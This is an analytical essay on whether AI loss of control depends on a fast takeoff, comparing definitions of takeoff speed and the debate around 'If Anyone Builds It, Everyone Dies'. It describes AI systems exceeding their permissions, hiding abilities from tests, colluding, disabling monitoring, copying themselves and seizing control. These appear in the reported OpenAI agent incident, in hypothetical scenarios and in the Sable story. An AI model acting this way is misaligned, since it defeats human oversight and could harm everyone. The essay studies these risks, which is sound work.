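# AI Takeoff Speed and Loss of Control: Whether the Risk Depends on a Fast Takeoff

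## What takeoff and loss of control mean

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that make the most important decisions. Many accounts of how humanity could lose control assume a takeoff of months, and people who find that speed implausible often also dismiss the danger. Dismissing it may be justified, but only if the danger depends on a fast takeoff.

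The question matters in practice now because AI already does part of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Those companies also disagree in public about pace. Anthropic has delayed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI's leaders responded by proposing flexible limits instead on how much smarter than humans an AI may become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had already called safety each company's job, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

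### Takeoff and timelines

A takeoff ends at superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project (a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development), says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the gap between the superintelligence and the best human has to be twice the gap between the best human and the median human. If the median person scores 50 on a test of legal reasoning and the best lawyer scores 100, a superintelligence would have to score 200. It would also need a comparable margin in chip design, diplomacy and nearly every other cognitive task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess.

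The starting point is harder to define. "Human-level" might mean AI that can do all the work of a scientist, or only all the work of a programmer. The length of the takeoff depends on this choice, which is one reason researchers use several competing measures of speed. As a rough guide, a fast takeoff lasts about a year or less and a slow one lasts several years or more. For example, if AI matched human experts in January 2030, the takeoff would be fast if AI reached superintelligence that September and slow if it did so in 2038.

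Timelines are forecasts of when takeoff starts or when AI passes some milestone along the way. People easily confuse them with takeoff speed, since "AI is coming slowly" could mean either a late date or a long takeoff. But AI could reach human level in 2040 and pass far beyond it in six months, which would be a late start and a fast takeoff. Or it could reach human level in 2028 and still fall short of superintelligence in 2045, which would be an early start and a very slow takeoff.

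In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra separates timelines from takeoff speed by fixing the date. She supposes that in mid-2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who improve batteries, robots, materials and other physical technology, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. In what she calls fast takeoff, AI research takes off first, producing vastly superhuman AI within months, and technologies that would have taken humans centuries follow within months, weeks or even days. In her slow takeoff, the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. She suspects that many people who don't worry about AI expect no takeoff at all, with research going only modestly faster or merely not slowing down. Her measure is progress in physical technology, which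 can lag well behind what AI systems are able to do. People with these different views could all agree on the 2028 date and still disagree about most of what would follow.

It is tempting to get the length of a takeoff by subtracting one forecast date from another. That goes wrong even within a single person's forecast. In the interview Lifland puts his median date for the automated coder, an AI that fully automates coding, at about 2032, and his median date for AI that beats top human experts at basically all cognitive tasks at about 2035. Three years apart, then. Yet his median for how long the step between them takes is only about 1.25 years. The reason is that both of his forecasts have long tails. He thinks that the automated coder may come much later than 2032, and that the step after it may take much longer than 1.25 years, and when one adds up two quantities that are each likelier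 to overshoot badly than to undershoot badly, the middle of the sum lands later than the sum of the middles. (The dates themselves have aged. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists an AI Futures Project update from November 2026 titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".)

Start date and speed may still be correlated, though researchers disagree on the direction. Cotra expects a slower takeoff to go with a later start. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the opposite case, that a slow takeoff is more likely if AI comes soon, partly because only a handful of companies would have to coordinate. In either case, a forecast needs to give both the start date and the speed.

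The "intelligence explosion" in that AI Futures Project title is accelerating AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, the larger workforce builds better AI systems, and those systems enlarge the workforce again. They reserve the term for cases where years of advances happen in months or less. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. The same kind of loop can also run slowly. Cotra's slow takeoff includes one, but it can't get going until AI has also automated the physical side of its own production, so it takes years. An intelligence explosion is therefore one possible cause of a fast takeoff rather than a synonym for it.

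### Misaligned AI and loss of control

Greater AI ability doesn't by itself cause humans to lose control. The usual worry is about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The agent could still navigate, but it had learned to reach a location instead of fetching the coin, and both goals would have produced the same behavior during training. Misalignment can also arise because developers reward an imperfect measure of what they want. In another experiment in the same review, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without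 making the answers correct more often.

The coin agent was misaligned, but nobody had lost control of it, because the researchers could switch it off and train another. The review defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. It lists three factors that would all have to be present: AI systems have abilities that could undermine human control, they have a tendency to use those abilities that way, and people deploy them somewhere that gives them the opportunity. Takeoff speed isn't one of the three factors, and the definition doesn't specify whether it affects any of them.

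Other definitions differ widely in what they count as loss of control. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared a range of them and sorted published scenarios into three degrees, based on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). "Deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

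Where the bar sits matters a good deal for the role of speed. Among the definitions that Stix and colleagues collected is one from a United States Senate bill, which counts an AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". That has already happened. In 2026, as Chan and colleagues recount, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 of its AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If that is loss of control, then it plainly doesn't require a fast takeoff, or any takeoff, and there is nothing left to discuss. But people could still stop those agents and change them, so the incident falls well short of a state in which humans can no longer correct, stop or replace the systems that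 make the biggest decisions. Extinction, on the other hand, is too high a bar. Humans could live on in comfort and still have no way of taking the decisions back. (Stix and colleagues leave this kind of disempowerment out of their scheme because it is so uncertain.)

### Sudden seizure, gradual handover and the point of no return

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts it as loss of control both when AI systems actively undermine control measures and when humans passively cede control. It also allows for gradual change, in which AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

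In a sudden seizure, a misaligned AI system that runs a company's data centres might disable the monitoring software over a weekend, copy itself to machines the company doesn't know about, and lock the staff out, so that by Monday they could no longer shut it down.

In a gradual handover, a country might let AI systems run its power grid, then its tax office, then its air defence, each time because they do the job better and more cheaply than people. Fifteen years later a new government wants to replace them, but none of its staff know how to run the grid by hand, switching the systems off would black out the hospitals, and the ministers' only advice on what to do comes from the same systems. Humans can lose control this way without anyone seizing it, and even without an AI system gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes this last point, treating human control as a matter of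 degree which AI can erode (for instance by shaping what people see of the world online) without taking control itself. When AI systems with unwanted goals do end up making the decisions that matter most, the loss of control is also an AI takeover.

Here, "sudden" and "gradual" describe how quickly decisions pass from humans to AI, while "fast" and "slow" takeoff describe how quickly AI's capabilities grow. One change can be fast while the other is slow. AI might improve slowly for fifteen years and then seize control in an afternoon. Or it might become superintelligent within a year, and companies and ministries might then willingly adopt it over several more years. A deliberate takeover can also be slow. Lifland argues that a misaligned system may do better to stay inside the company that built it than to escape, because the company and then the government will hand it more and more of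 their decisions anyway.

Both kinds of loss can have a point of no return, after which humans can no longer regain control, and it may come years before anyone sees harm. Lifland puts that moment in late 2027 in AI 2027, a scenario he co-wrote, but the misaligned AI systems don't kill nearly everyone until 2030. For most people, the two years in between look fine. In the power grid example, the point of no return might be the retirement of the last engineers who could have run the grid without AI, and it would pass unnoticed. The time available for a response therefore runs from the first sign of trouble to the point of no return, even if a visible disaster comes later or never comes.

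### Three questions about speed

People who ask whether loss of control depends on a fast takeoff may be asking whether a fast takeoff is necessary (a slow one would never end in loss of control), whether it is sufficient (a fast one always would), or whether the probability of loss of control changes with takeoff speed.

The answers can differ. Suppose a hundred ships pass a rocky coast at 20 knots and another hundred pass it at 8 knots, and 20 of the fast ships and 5 of the slow ones hit the rocks. High speed wasn't necessary for a wreck, since 5 slow ships also hit the rocks, perhaps because of a jammed rudder or a sleeping lookout. It wasn't sufficient either, since 80 fast ships got through. But it raised the probability of a wreck from 5% to 20%. A fast ship has less time between sighting the rocks and reaching them, and it needs more distance to stop, so its point of no return is farther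 from the rocks.

The number of wrecks at each speed could be different on another coast. If fog hides the rocks until it is too late to stop at either speed, slow ships might be wrecked as often as fast ones, only later in the day. If the charts are good and every lookout is awake, perhaps all the slow ships stop in time and a few fast ones don't. High speed is then necessary for a wreck, but far from sufficient.

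In symbols, P(L | fast) is the probability of loss of control given a fast takeoff, and P(L | slow) is the probability given a slow one, leaving aside intermediate speeds. A fast takeoff is necessary for loss of control if P(L | slow) = 0 and sufficient if P(L | fast) = 1. Speed affects the probability if the two values differ. Someone who rejects the risk because a fast takeoff is implausible needs P(L | slow) to be zero or small enough to ignore. Showing that P(L | fast) is larger isn't enough, because P(L | slow) could still be too large to ignore.

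The third question is easy to get wrong because fast takeoffs could be more dangerous even if speed is not the main cause. A fierce race between AI companies, for example, could produce both a faster takeoff and less care over safety. Slowing the takeoff might then not help much if the companies remained just as careless.

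## How fast and slow takeoff are defined

Researchers measure takeoff speed by calendar time, the gap between named milestones, economic growth, and breaks from earlier trends. The same takeoff can be fast on one measure and slow on another, so people who disagree about whether takeoff will be fast may expect the same events.

### Calendar time and milestones

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Daniel Kokotajlo's summary in a study for the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom's fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. Some writers use "slow" for much shorter periods, including a textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, which describes gradual improvement over months or years as a slow takeoff. If AI went from human level to superintelligence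 in eighteen months, the takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow by the textbook's.

A duration also needs a start and an end that people can recognise. Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses milestones in his *Takeoff speeds report*. His main measure runs from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. For example, if people had earned $50 trillion from cognitive work that year, AI would reach the 20% milestone when it could readily automate tasks that accounted for $10 trillion of those earnings.

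AI "could readily automate" a task if adapting the work to AI would be profitable, organisations could do it within a year if they made it a priority, and there is enough computing power to replace every human who does the task. Billing work that a hospital could hand to AI next month counts towards the percentage even if the hospital hasn't done so. Legal work doesn't count if the AI that can do it needs a whole data centre to run one copy, because there wouldn't be enough computing power to replace the world's lawyers.

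The AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, measures takeoff from the automated coder to superintelligence, which can give a very different number from Davidson's for the same future. Davidson's interval ends when AI can do virtually everything a human mind can, which is roughly where Bostrom's takeoff begins. For example, AI might take nine years to go from 20% of tasks to 100%, then become superintelligent over a weekend. Davidson's measure would give nine years, but Bostrom would call the takeoff fast. The automated coder could arrive at almost any point in those nine years, since programming is only a small part of the world's cognitive work. The AI Futures Project's measure could therefore give almost any length from a few days to nine years. A forecast of "a two-year takeoff" is hard to interpret unless it states its start and end points.

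### Christiano's test

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output, which avoids having to judge how intelligent an AI system is. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four-year interval must end by the time the one-year interval starts. Otherwise, any takeoff with a one-year doubling would count as slow, because the four years ending with that doubling would contain it. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

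To see whether failing this test would be unprecedented, Kokotajlo searched estimates of world output since prehistory for times when the economy doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled in four times as many. He found two, and the Industrial Revolution wasn't one of them. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, but the records are very thin. Davidson finds that each doubling between 1100 and 1913 took between a third and a half as long as the one before it. He treats a ratio of 4 or more between successive doubling times as fast and a ratio of 2 or less as slow. By that standard, a fast takeoff would be a sharper acceleration than any in the last 5,000 years.

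But even Christiano's slow takeoff is extremely fast by ordinary standards. The world economy would double in four years, which takes growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling could follow soon afterwards. The economy currently grows at about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 24 years, and Davidson notes that growth last exceeded 5% in 2006. Christiano has compared slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely, according to a quotation in the wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*.

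The word "slow" is therefore misleading. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complains in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that people use the word to mean "smooth". He argues that a smooth takeoff might even finish earlier than a sudden one, because AI that becomes useful early can also start speeding up AI research early. He expects policymakers who hear "slow" to think they have plenty of time.

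AI can also improve gradually and still fail the test. A reply to the post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives a simple example in which AI can completely replace human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from two to four times human output. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was about 1% of human output, so total output almost doubled over those four years from AI growth alone, and ordinary growth in human output makes it a full doubling. This takeoff is slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and total output has not come close to a four-year doubling before then. This takeoff is fast, even though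 AI output grew at a steady rate.

### Why Yudkowsky objected

In a published online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to defining takeoff speed by economic growth. Christiano had described fast takeoff as growth that accelerates from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky replied that in his main scenario, growth instead stays at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. He was willing to say that Christiano's four-year doubling won't happen first, as long as an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counts as a doubling of world output, but he thought this was a strange way to describe his view.

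One reason he expects growth to stay flat is that regulation and slow adoption keep useful AI out of the economy. AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but design time isn't what delays vaccines. The other reason is that an AI system may choose to do nothing suspicious until it can hide everything it does. If a system can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators, it has good reason to wait, but a successor that can hide everything can act. The successor could then take over even if it was nearly equal in ability to the earlier system, which had no visible effect, and came only hours later.

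Christiano, by contrast, argues that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will build slightly less powerful AI that transforms the world almost as much. Yudkowsky grants that the weaker AI will exist but denies that its effects will be nearly as large. He points to chimpanzees, which have most of the same brain machinery as humans but far less than a tenth of their impact. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve abilities that had never been selected for. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so they should find such changes early, while the gains are still modest. Yudkowsky says the chimpanzee case still shows that a small design change can add a very wide range of abilities at once.

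Christiano has the stronger argument about chimpanzees. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also concludes that the analogy shouldn't carry much weight. But Christiano's answer doesn't show that world output is a good measure. Even if AI abilities improve as smoothly as he expects, output could stay on trend while AI becomes very dangerous if AI systems can hide their abilities, or if regulators keep them off the roads and out of hospitals.

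### Discontinuity

A takeoff can be fast without any sudden jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a technological discontinuity as an advance that pushes a measure of progress well above what earlier progress predicted. The size of the jump is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives an example. Suppose the record for some technology stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new invention reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large.

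Whether a development counts as a discontinuity depends a good deal on what one measures and which trend line one uses. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in energy released per unit of weight, but there is no clear sign of a jump in energy per dollar. The *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if one fits a curve that steepens over time. So if AI progress had been visibly accelerating for years, a very rapid final year might still fit the trend. AI Impacts similarly argues that intelligence explosions aren't strictly discontinuities, because each step is only slightly faster than the one before.

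Large jumps in technological progress are rare. AI Impacts found ten events that clearly produced jumps equal to a century or more of progress at the previous rate, even though it searched where it expected to find them. It also found no convincing reason to think that AI will be an exception. This is decent evidence against a sudden leap from weak AI to superintelligence. It is much weaker evidence about whether takeoff will last one year or ten, because progress can be smooth and still very fast.

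Without a jump in AI progress, some routes to loss of control would be less likely. AI Impacts suggests that one group probably needs a large discontinuity to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. However, AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?* says that AI could take over the world "without a step change in anything", but that this seems less likely.

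### One project or the whole economy

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson held a long debate, mainly about whether a single project could pull far ahead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected it as a book. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that makes tools for improving its own tools. It keeps the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work.

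Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Then Engelbart lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed without ever coming close to a takeover. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. He also thought that leaks and shared standards help competitors catch up, and that this is why farming and industry spread more evenly than earlier breakthroughs in the history of life.

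Yudkowsky put more weight on how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability to improve. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers, but they still had to think of every new idea themselves, at human speed. An AI system that designs a better AI system doesn't have that limit. Engelbart's failure is therefore fairly weak evidence about AI that does research itself, though Hanson's point about leaks applies to both.

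In a passage quoted in *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, Hanson says the issue is how fast one AI system grows relative to the rest of the world. He never denied that an economy based on AI would grow faster. One system's relative growth is separate from the speed of the takeoff. World output could double every month while fifty companies stay level with one another, which would be a fast takeoff with no leader. One company could also gain on its rivals by 10% a year for thirty years and end up dominating them without a fast takeoff.

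### Software and factories

An intelligence explosion can begin in software, without new construction, if AI systems find better algorithms and run the results on existing chips. An industrial explosion happens when AI-run factories build robots, the robots build more factories, power stations and chip plants, and physical production starts to multiply. This would probably come later, because shipping machines and digging new mines take time.

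The delay helps explain why economic output is a poor guide to what AI can do. In the growth model that Davidson uses, an unlimited supply of AI thinking would raise world output only about fourfold if buildings, machines and technology stayed as they were. AI workers could design any number of houses, for example, but would still need bricks to build them. He therefore separates the speed at which AI capabilities improve from the speed at which AI changes the world. Capabilities might improve within months while regulators take several decades to let AI into the economy. Or regulation might keep AI's economic effect close to zero until a misaligned system suddenly disempowers humanity, in which case AI would change the world faster than its capabilities had improved.

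### The same takeoff under each definition

Suppose AI fully automates coding in January 2030, matches human experts in general that spring, and reaches superintelligence in January 2031. World output grows 3% a year until then and doubles during 2031 as robots and factories multiply.

| Definition | What happens in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's durations | Human level to superintelligence takes about nine months | Moderate |
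| Automated coder to superintelligence | Takes 12 months | Fast, if fast means about a year or less |
| 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Nobody has said when AI reached 20% | Unknown |
| Christiano's test | Output grows by less than 13% in the four years before it doubles in one | Fast |
| Discontinuity in AI ability | A steep year that may follow from earlier acceleration | Possibly none |

The result in the last row depends on which trend is measured, because the economy can jump while AI ability stays continuous. Suppose a broad index of AI ability had been rising by 10 points a year and rises by 60 points during 2030. That is six years of progress in one year, a discontinuity of 5 years, which is too small for AI Impacts to call even moderate. If world output doubles in one year, the discontinuity is about 22 years, since doubling takes about 23 years at 3% growth.

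The example also doesn't specify who reaches superintelligence. Every row of the table would stay the same whether one company had the only superintelligence in January 2031 or ten companies reached it in the same week.

### Response time

For keeping control, the most useful measure is response time, which compares how long people have between recognising a danger and the point of no return with how long their institutions need to act. Suppose that in June 2030 engineers catch a company's AI system sabotaging safety tests, and that by November it runs so much of the company and its security that nobody can remove it. In those five months, the company's directors could stop the system in a day, but a legislature that takes two years to pass a law would act too late.

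World output grows at 3% through all of this. Anyone waiting for economic growth to accelerate would first see it in 2031, after humans had already lost control. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that this order of events is quite likely. Transforming the world economy means designing products, building factories and replacing workers, which requires AI that is cheaper than people. But a single AI system might become the power behind a political faction even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. To take control, an AI system might only have to convince the people in charge that its safety training worked, and many respected humans would already be saying so.

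Kokotajlo offers European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to reverse it, but world growth didn't pick up much until about 1850. The analogy deserves limited weight because one could choose other episodes, and Kokotajlo doesn't rely on it heavily. Still, it shows that a large shift in power can come well before a large rise in output.

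He proposes defining a slow takeoff by conditions before the first possible point of no return. Takeoff is slower to the extent that people can learn from small failures, AI systems differ from one another, the public is alarmed, many groups share in AI progress, and the world has already become strange. He admits that nobody could settle a bet with this definition. It also mixes conditions that help people respond with conditions that may not. For example, if ten groups each have powerful AI, it is harder for any one of them to dominate, but all ten have to agree to a treaty.

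Response time is easier to compare across scenarios, and a longer takeoff doesn't always increase it. In a twelve-year takeoff, the danger might only become recognisable in the eleventh year, six months before the point of no return, while in a one-year takeoff, clear signs might have appeared three years before it began. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an intelligence explosion would force decisions on a timescale far shorter than institutions are designed for. If a safety law takes three years to pass, increasing response time from six months to two years still doesn't leave enough time to pass it, but it could allow a regulator to complete a one-year investigation and order a shutdown.

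## What speed does in the classic argument for loss of control

The classic argument that humans will lose control of AI comes from Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Yudkowsky worked out much of it in the 2000s, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* presents a more developed version. It has four main premises:

1. AI passes quickly from below human ability to far above it.
2. The AI is misaligned, and nobody discovers and fixes this in time.
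3. The AI gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to take control.
4. Nobody can correct or stop the AI afterwards.

Two further claims, neither of which depends on takeoff speed, explain why a misaligned AI would take control if it could. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an AI of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal, so a very capable AI won't necessarily be kind. Instrumental convergence means that AI systems with very different goals would benefit from the same things, such as money, computing power and staying switched on. For example, an AI that wants to prove theorems and an AI that wants to make paperclips could both use a national power grid.

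A fast takeoff matters to the argument because it makes the other premises more likely. If takeoff lasts a month, people will probably not find and fix misalignment in time, and rivals will probably not catch up with the leading AI. If takeoff is slow, these reasons no longer apply, but the other premises could still be true for other reasons.

### How fast the takeoff has to be

Early versions of the argument assumed extreme speed. In 2008 Yudkowsky pictured a small team of programmers in a basement using some deep insights to create an AI that can reprogram itself, which starts an intelligence explosion. Ben Garfinkel, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), quotes this scenario and says that a fast takeoff was arguably the central premise of the classic argument. Writers often began by arguing for a fast takeoff, inferred that one AI could gain a decisive strategic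 advantage, and based the rest of their argument on that. Garfinkel accepts that there may be very strong arguments without this premise, but he thinks the arguments people actually made relied on it and so didn't justify very high confidence in catastrophe.

Yudkowsky used looser wording later, in a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. He listed orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the possibility that AI gains ability very rapidly, ends up with a very large advantage in ability, or does some of both. An AI that took thirty years to become far more capable than humanity would fit the second option.

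Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed Garfinkel's account in a reply. He couldn't remember any writing that called a fast takeoff necessary, but he agreed that a takeoff of between one week and ten years is a core premise of the classic argument. These limits are Habryka's own reading, not figures set by Yudkowsky or Bostrom. He thinks the basic argument is much the same whether takeoff lasts a week or a year, although a year would allow some more ways of reducing the risk. He also says the situation would be very different if AI spent five years or more within the human range, which he thinks few people expect. So on his account the argument may start to weaken well before the ten-year limit, depending on how much of the takeoff AI spends near human level.

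If Habryka is right, someone who shows that takeoff will last four years instead of four months hasn't refuted the classic argument. They would also have to show that people could use the extra time to prevent a takeover.

### Time to correct mistakes

A fast takeoff leaves little time for correction. Suppose researchers need eighteen months to develop and test a fix after noticing a fault in their training methods. In a six-month takeoff, they would still be working on the fix when AI became too powerful to correct. In a six-year takeoff, they could fix four such faults one after another.

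But the eighteen months only begin when somebody notices the fault. A misaligned AI that behaves well whenever someone might be watching could hide the fault for six years as well as for six months. Extra years then help only if they bring new chances of catching it. If researchers had an independent 30% chance of catching the AI each year, they would have a 97% chance of catching it within ten years. But if every test only checks how the AI behaves, and the AI can always tell when it is being tested, ten years of tests may reveal no more than one year would. Concealment can therefore have the same effect as speed, but only until researchers invent a kind of test that the AI can't recognize, and a slow takeoff gives them longer to invent one.

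People might also discover the fault but be unable to act on it because they depend on the AI, like the government that could no longer run its power grid by hand. A longer takeoff can make this problem worse, since it gives more organisations time to lose the staff and skills they would need to work without the AI.

### Turning a small lead into dominance

Speed can also make a small lead decisive. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival when it automates its research. If automation makes progress twenty times faster, the company will make five years of progress, measured at the current pace, before the rival automates its own research. If progress only becomes twice as fast, the lead will grow to just six months of progress.

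Even a lead of five years' progress may not be enough to dominate everyone else. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 fighting a modern army. To gain two centuries of progress in three months, a company would have to progress 800 times faster. A much smaller lead might be enough, especially if it includes the ability to break into rivals' computers. This part of the argument therefore requires either very fast progress or a small lead that is decisive.

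A widely deployed AI system might not need a lead over its rivals. If copies of one system handle payments, purchasing and computer security for half the world's banks and ministries, they could seize control together even if a rival company had an equally capable system. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AI systems waiting until they could win a war.

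This only works if the AI systems cooperate against humans. Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that there could be billions of highly competent AI agents by the time a superintelligence exists, and that many of them might resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humans wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side. Kraus replies that alignment may not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. His reply is more convincing in a world with many different AI systems than in one where most organisations use copies of the same system, because the copies would probably share the same faults.

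### Learning from weaker systems

Developers can only test the AI systems they already have. If it takes two months to test a system and a better one arrives every two weeks, the results are about four generations out of date by the time testing ends. In a fast takeoff, the latest system may be much more capable than the one tested.

A discontinuity would skip some of the intermediate systems, so researchers could never study them, however much time they had. A fast but continuous takeoff would still produce all of these systems but leave little time to study them. A discontinuity could happen even in a ten-year takeoff, if AI improves slowly for nine years and then jumps.

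Older versions of the argument included another reason to distrust earlier tests. According to Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, Yudkowsky expected that an AI that rapidly rewrites itself would have a sudden and extreme change in values. Tests run before such a change would reveal little about the AI's goals afterwards.

Tests can also mislead when AI improves slowly and its values stay the same. An AI that has no chance of taking control gains nothing by trying, so it may behave just as an aligned AI would. Similarly, a dishonest cashier might never steal while the manager is standing by the till. A year of honest work under those conditions is weak evidence of how the cashier will behave when the manager goes on holiday, because the cashier could start stealing once there is an opportunity, without becoming any cleverer or greedier.

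### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Companies build AI systems by training them, and engineers can't read a system's goals from the billions of numbers that training produces. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence would have goals nobody intended, that it would defeat humanity, and that humanity would get only one chance to avoid this.

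The book compares alignment to three difficult kinds of engineering. Faults in space probes often appear only after launch, nuclear reactions can accelerate faster than operators can respond, and computer security has to withstand an intelligent attacker who looks for every gap. Speed matters mainly in the reactor comparison. Engineers can't reach a probe to repair it after launch, for example, however long its journey takes.

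Collier is worried about superintelligence, but she argues that the book can't reach its conclusion without a fast takeoff. She thinks its claim that humanity "only gets one shot" rests on an unstated assumption that today's AI is too different from superintelligence for us to learn anything useful from it. If AI progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, she expects people to have more than one shot. She complains that the book covers the idea of a fast takeoff in two sentences of its introduction and never defends it. She also points out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, whereas real systems have spent years in that range. This is good evidence against a takeoff that lasts days, but weaker evidence about what happens once AI systems do most AI research themselves.

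Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, defended the same position in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the letters stand for the book's title). He thinks an intelligence explosion is at least somewhat likely, but that catastrophe is the most likely outcome even if AI improves relatively slowly. How quickly superintelligence arrives doesn't affect the claims that it is possible, that its goals will be alien, that training can't make it reliably kind and that it will seek power. He also says that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote a story in which the AI can't improve itself very much until well after humans have lost control. The AI considers starting an intelligence explosion but decides against it because it doesn't yet know how to ensure that its improved version would keep its goals.

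Clara Collier originally wrote that the book's argument depends on an intelligence explosion, but in her reply to Harms she withdrew this claim as too extreme. She still thinks the argument requires "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AI with general human-level ability and earlier systems. Because this is a claim about a jump, her disagreement with Harms was no longer mainly about speed.

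Collier and Harms also agree about more than their first essays suggested. Collier says that the case for catastrophe may be plausible without a discontinuity, but she can't see how it could be certain. She would accept that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. Harms replied that he too thinks the book fails to show that catastrophe is certain. The book puts P(L | slow) close to 1 if people build superintelligence soon. Collier thinks it is lower, but her argument doesn't imply that it is close to zero, so her review doesn't support dismissing the risk on the grounds that takeoff will be slow.

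### Is the book's own story discontinuous?

In the story, a company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable and sets it to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable works out how to get around its safety training, steals a copy of its own weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and runs the copy where nobody is monitoring it. It later gains access to biology labs and starts a pandemic, and it improves itself into a true superintelligence only after that.

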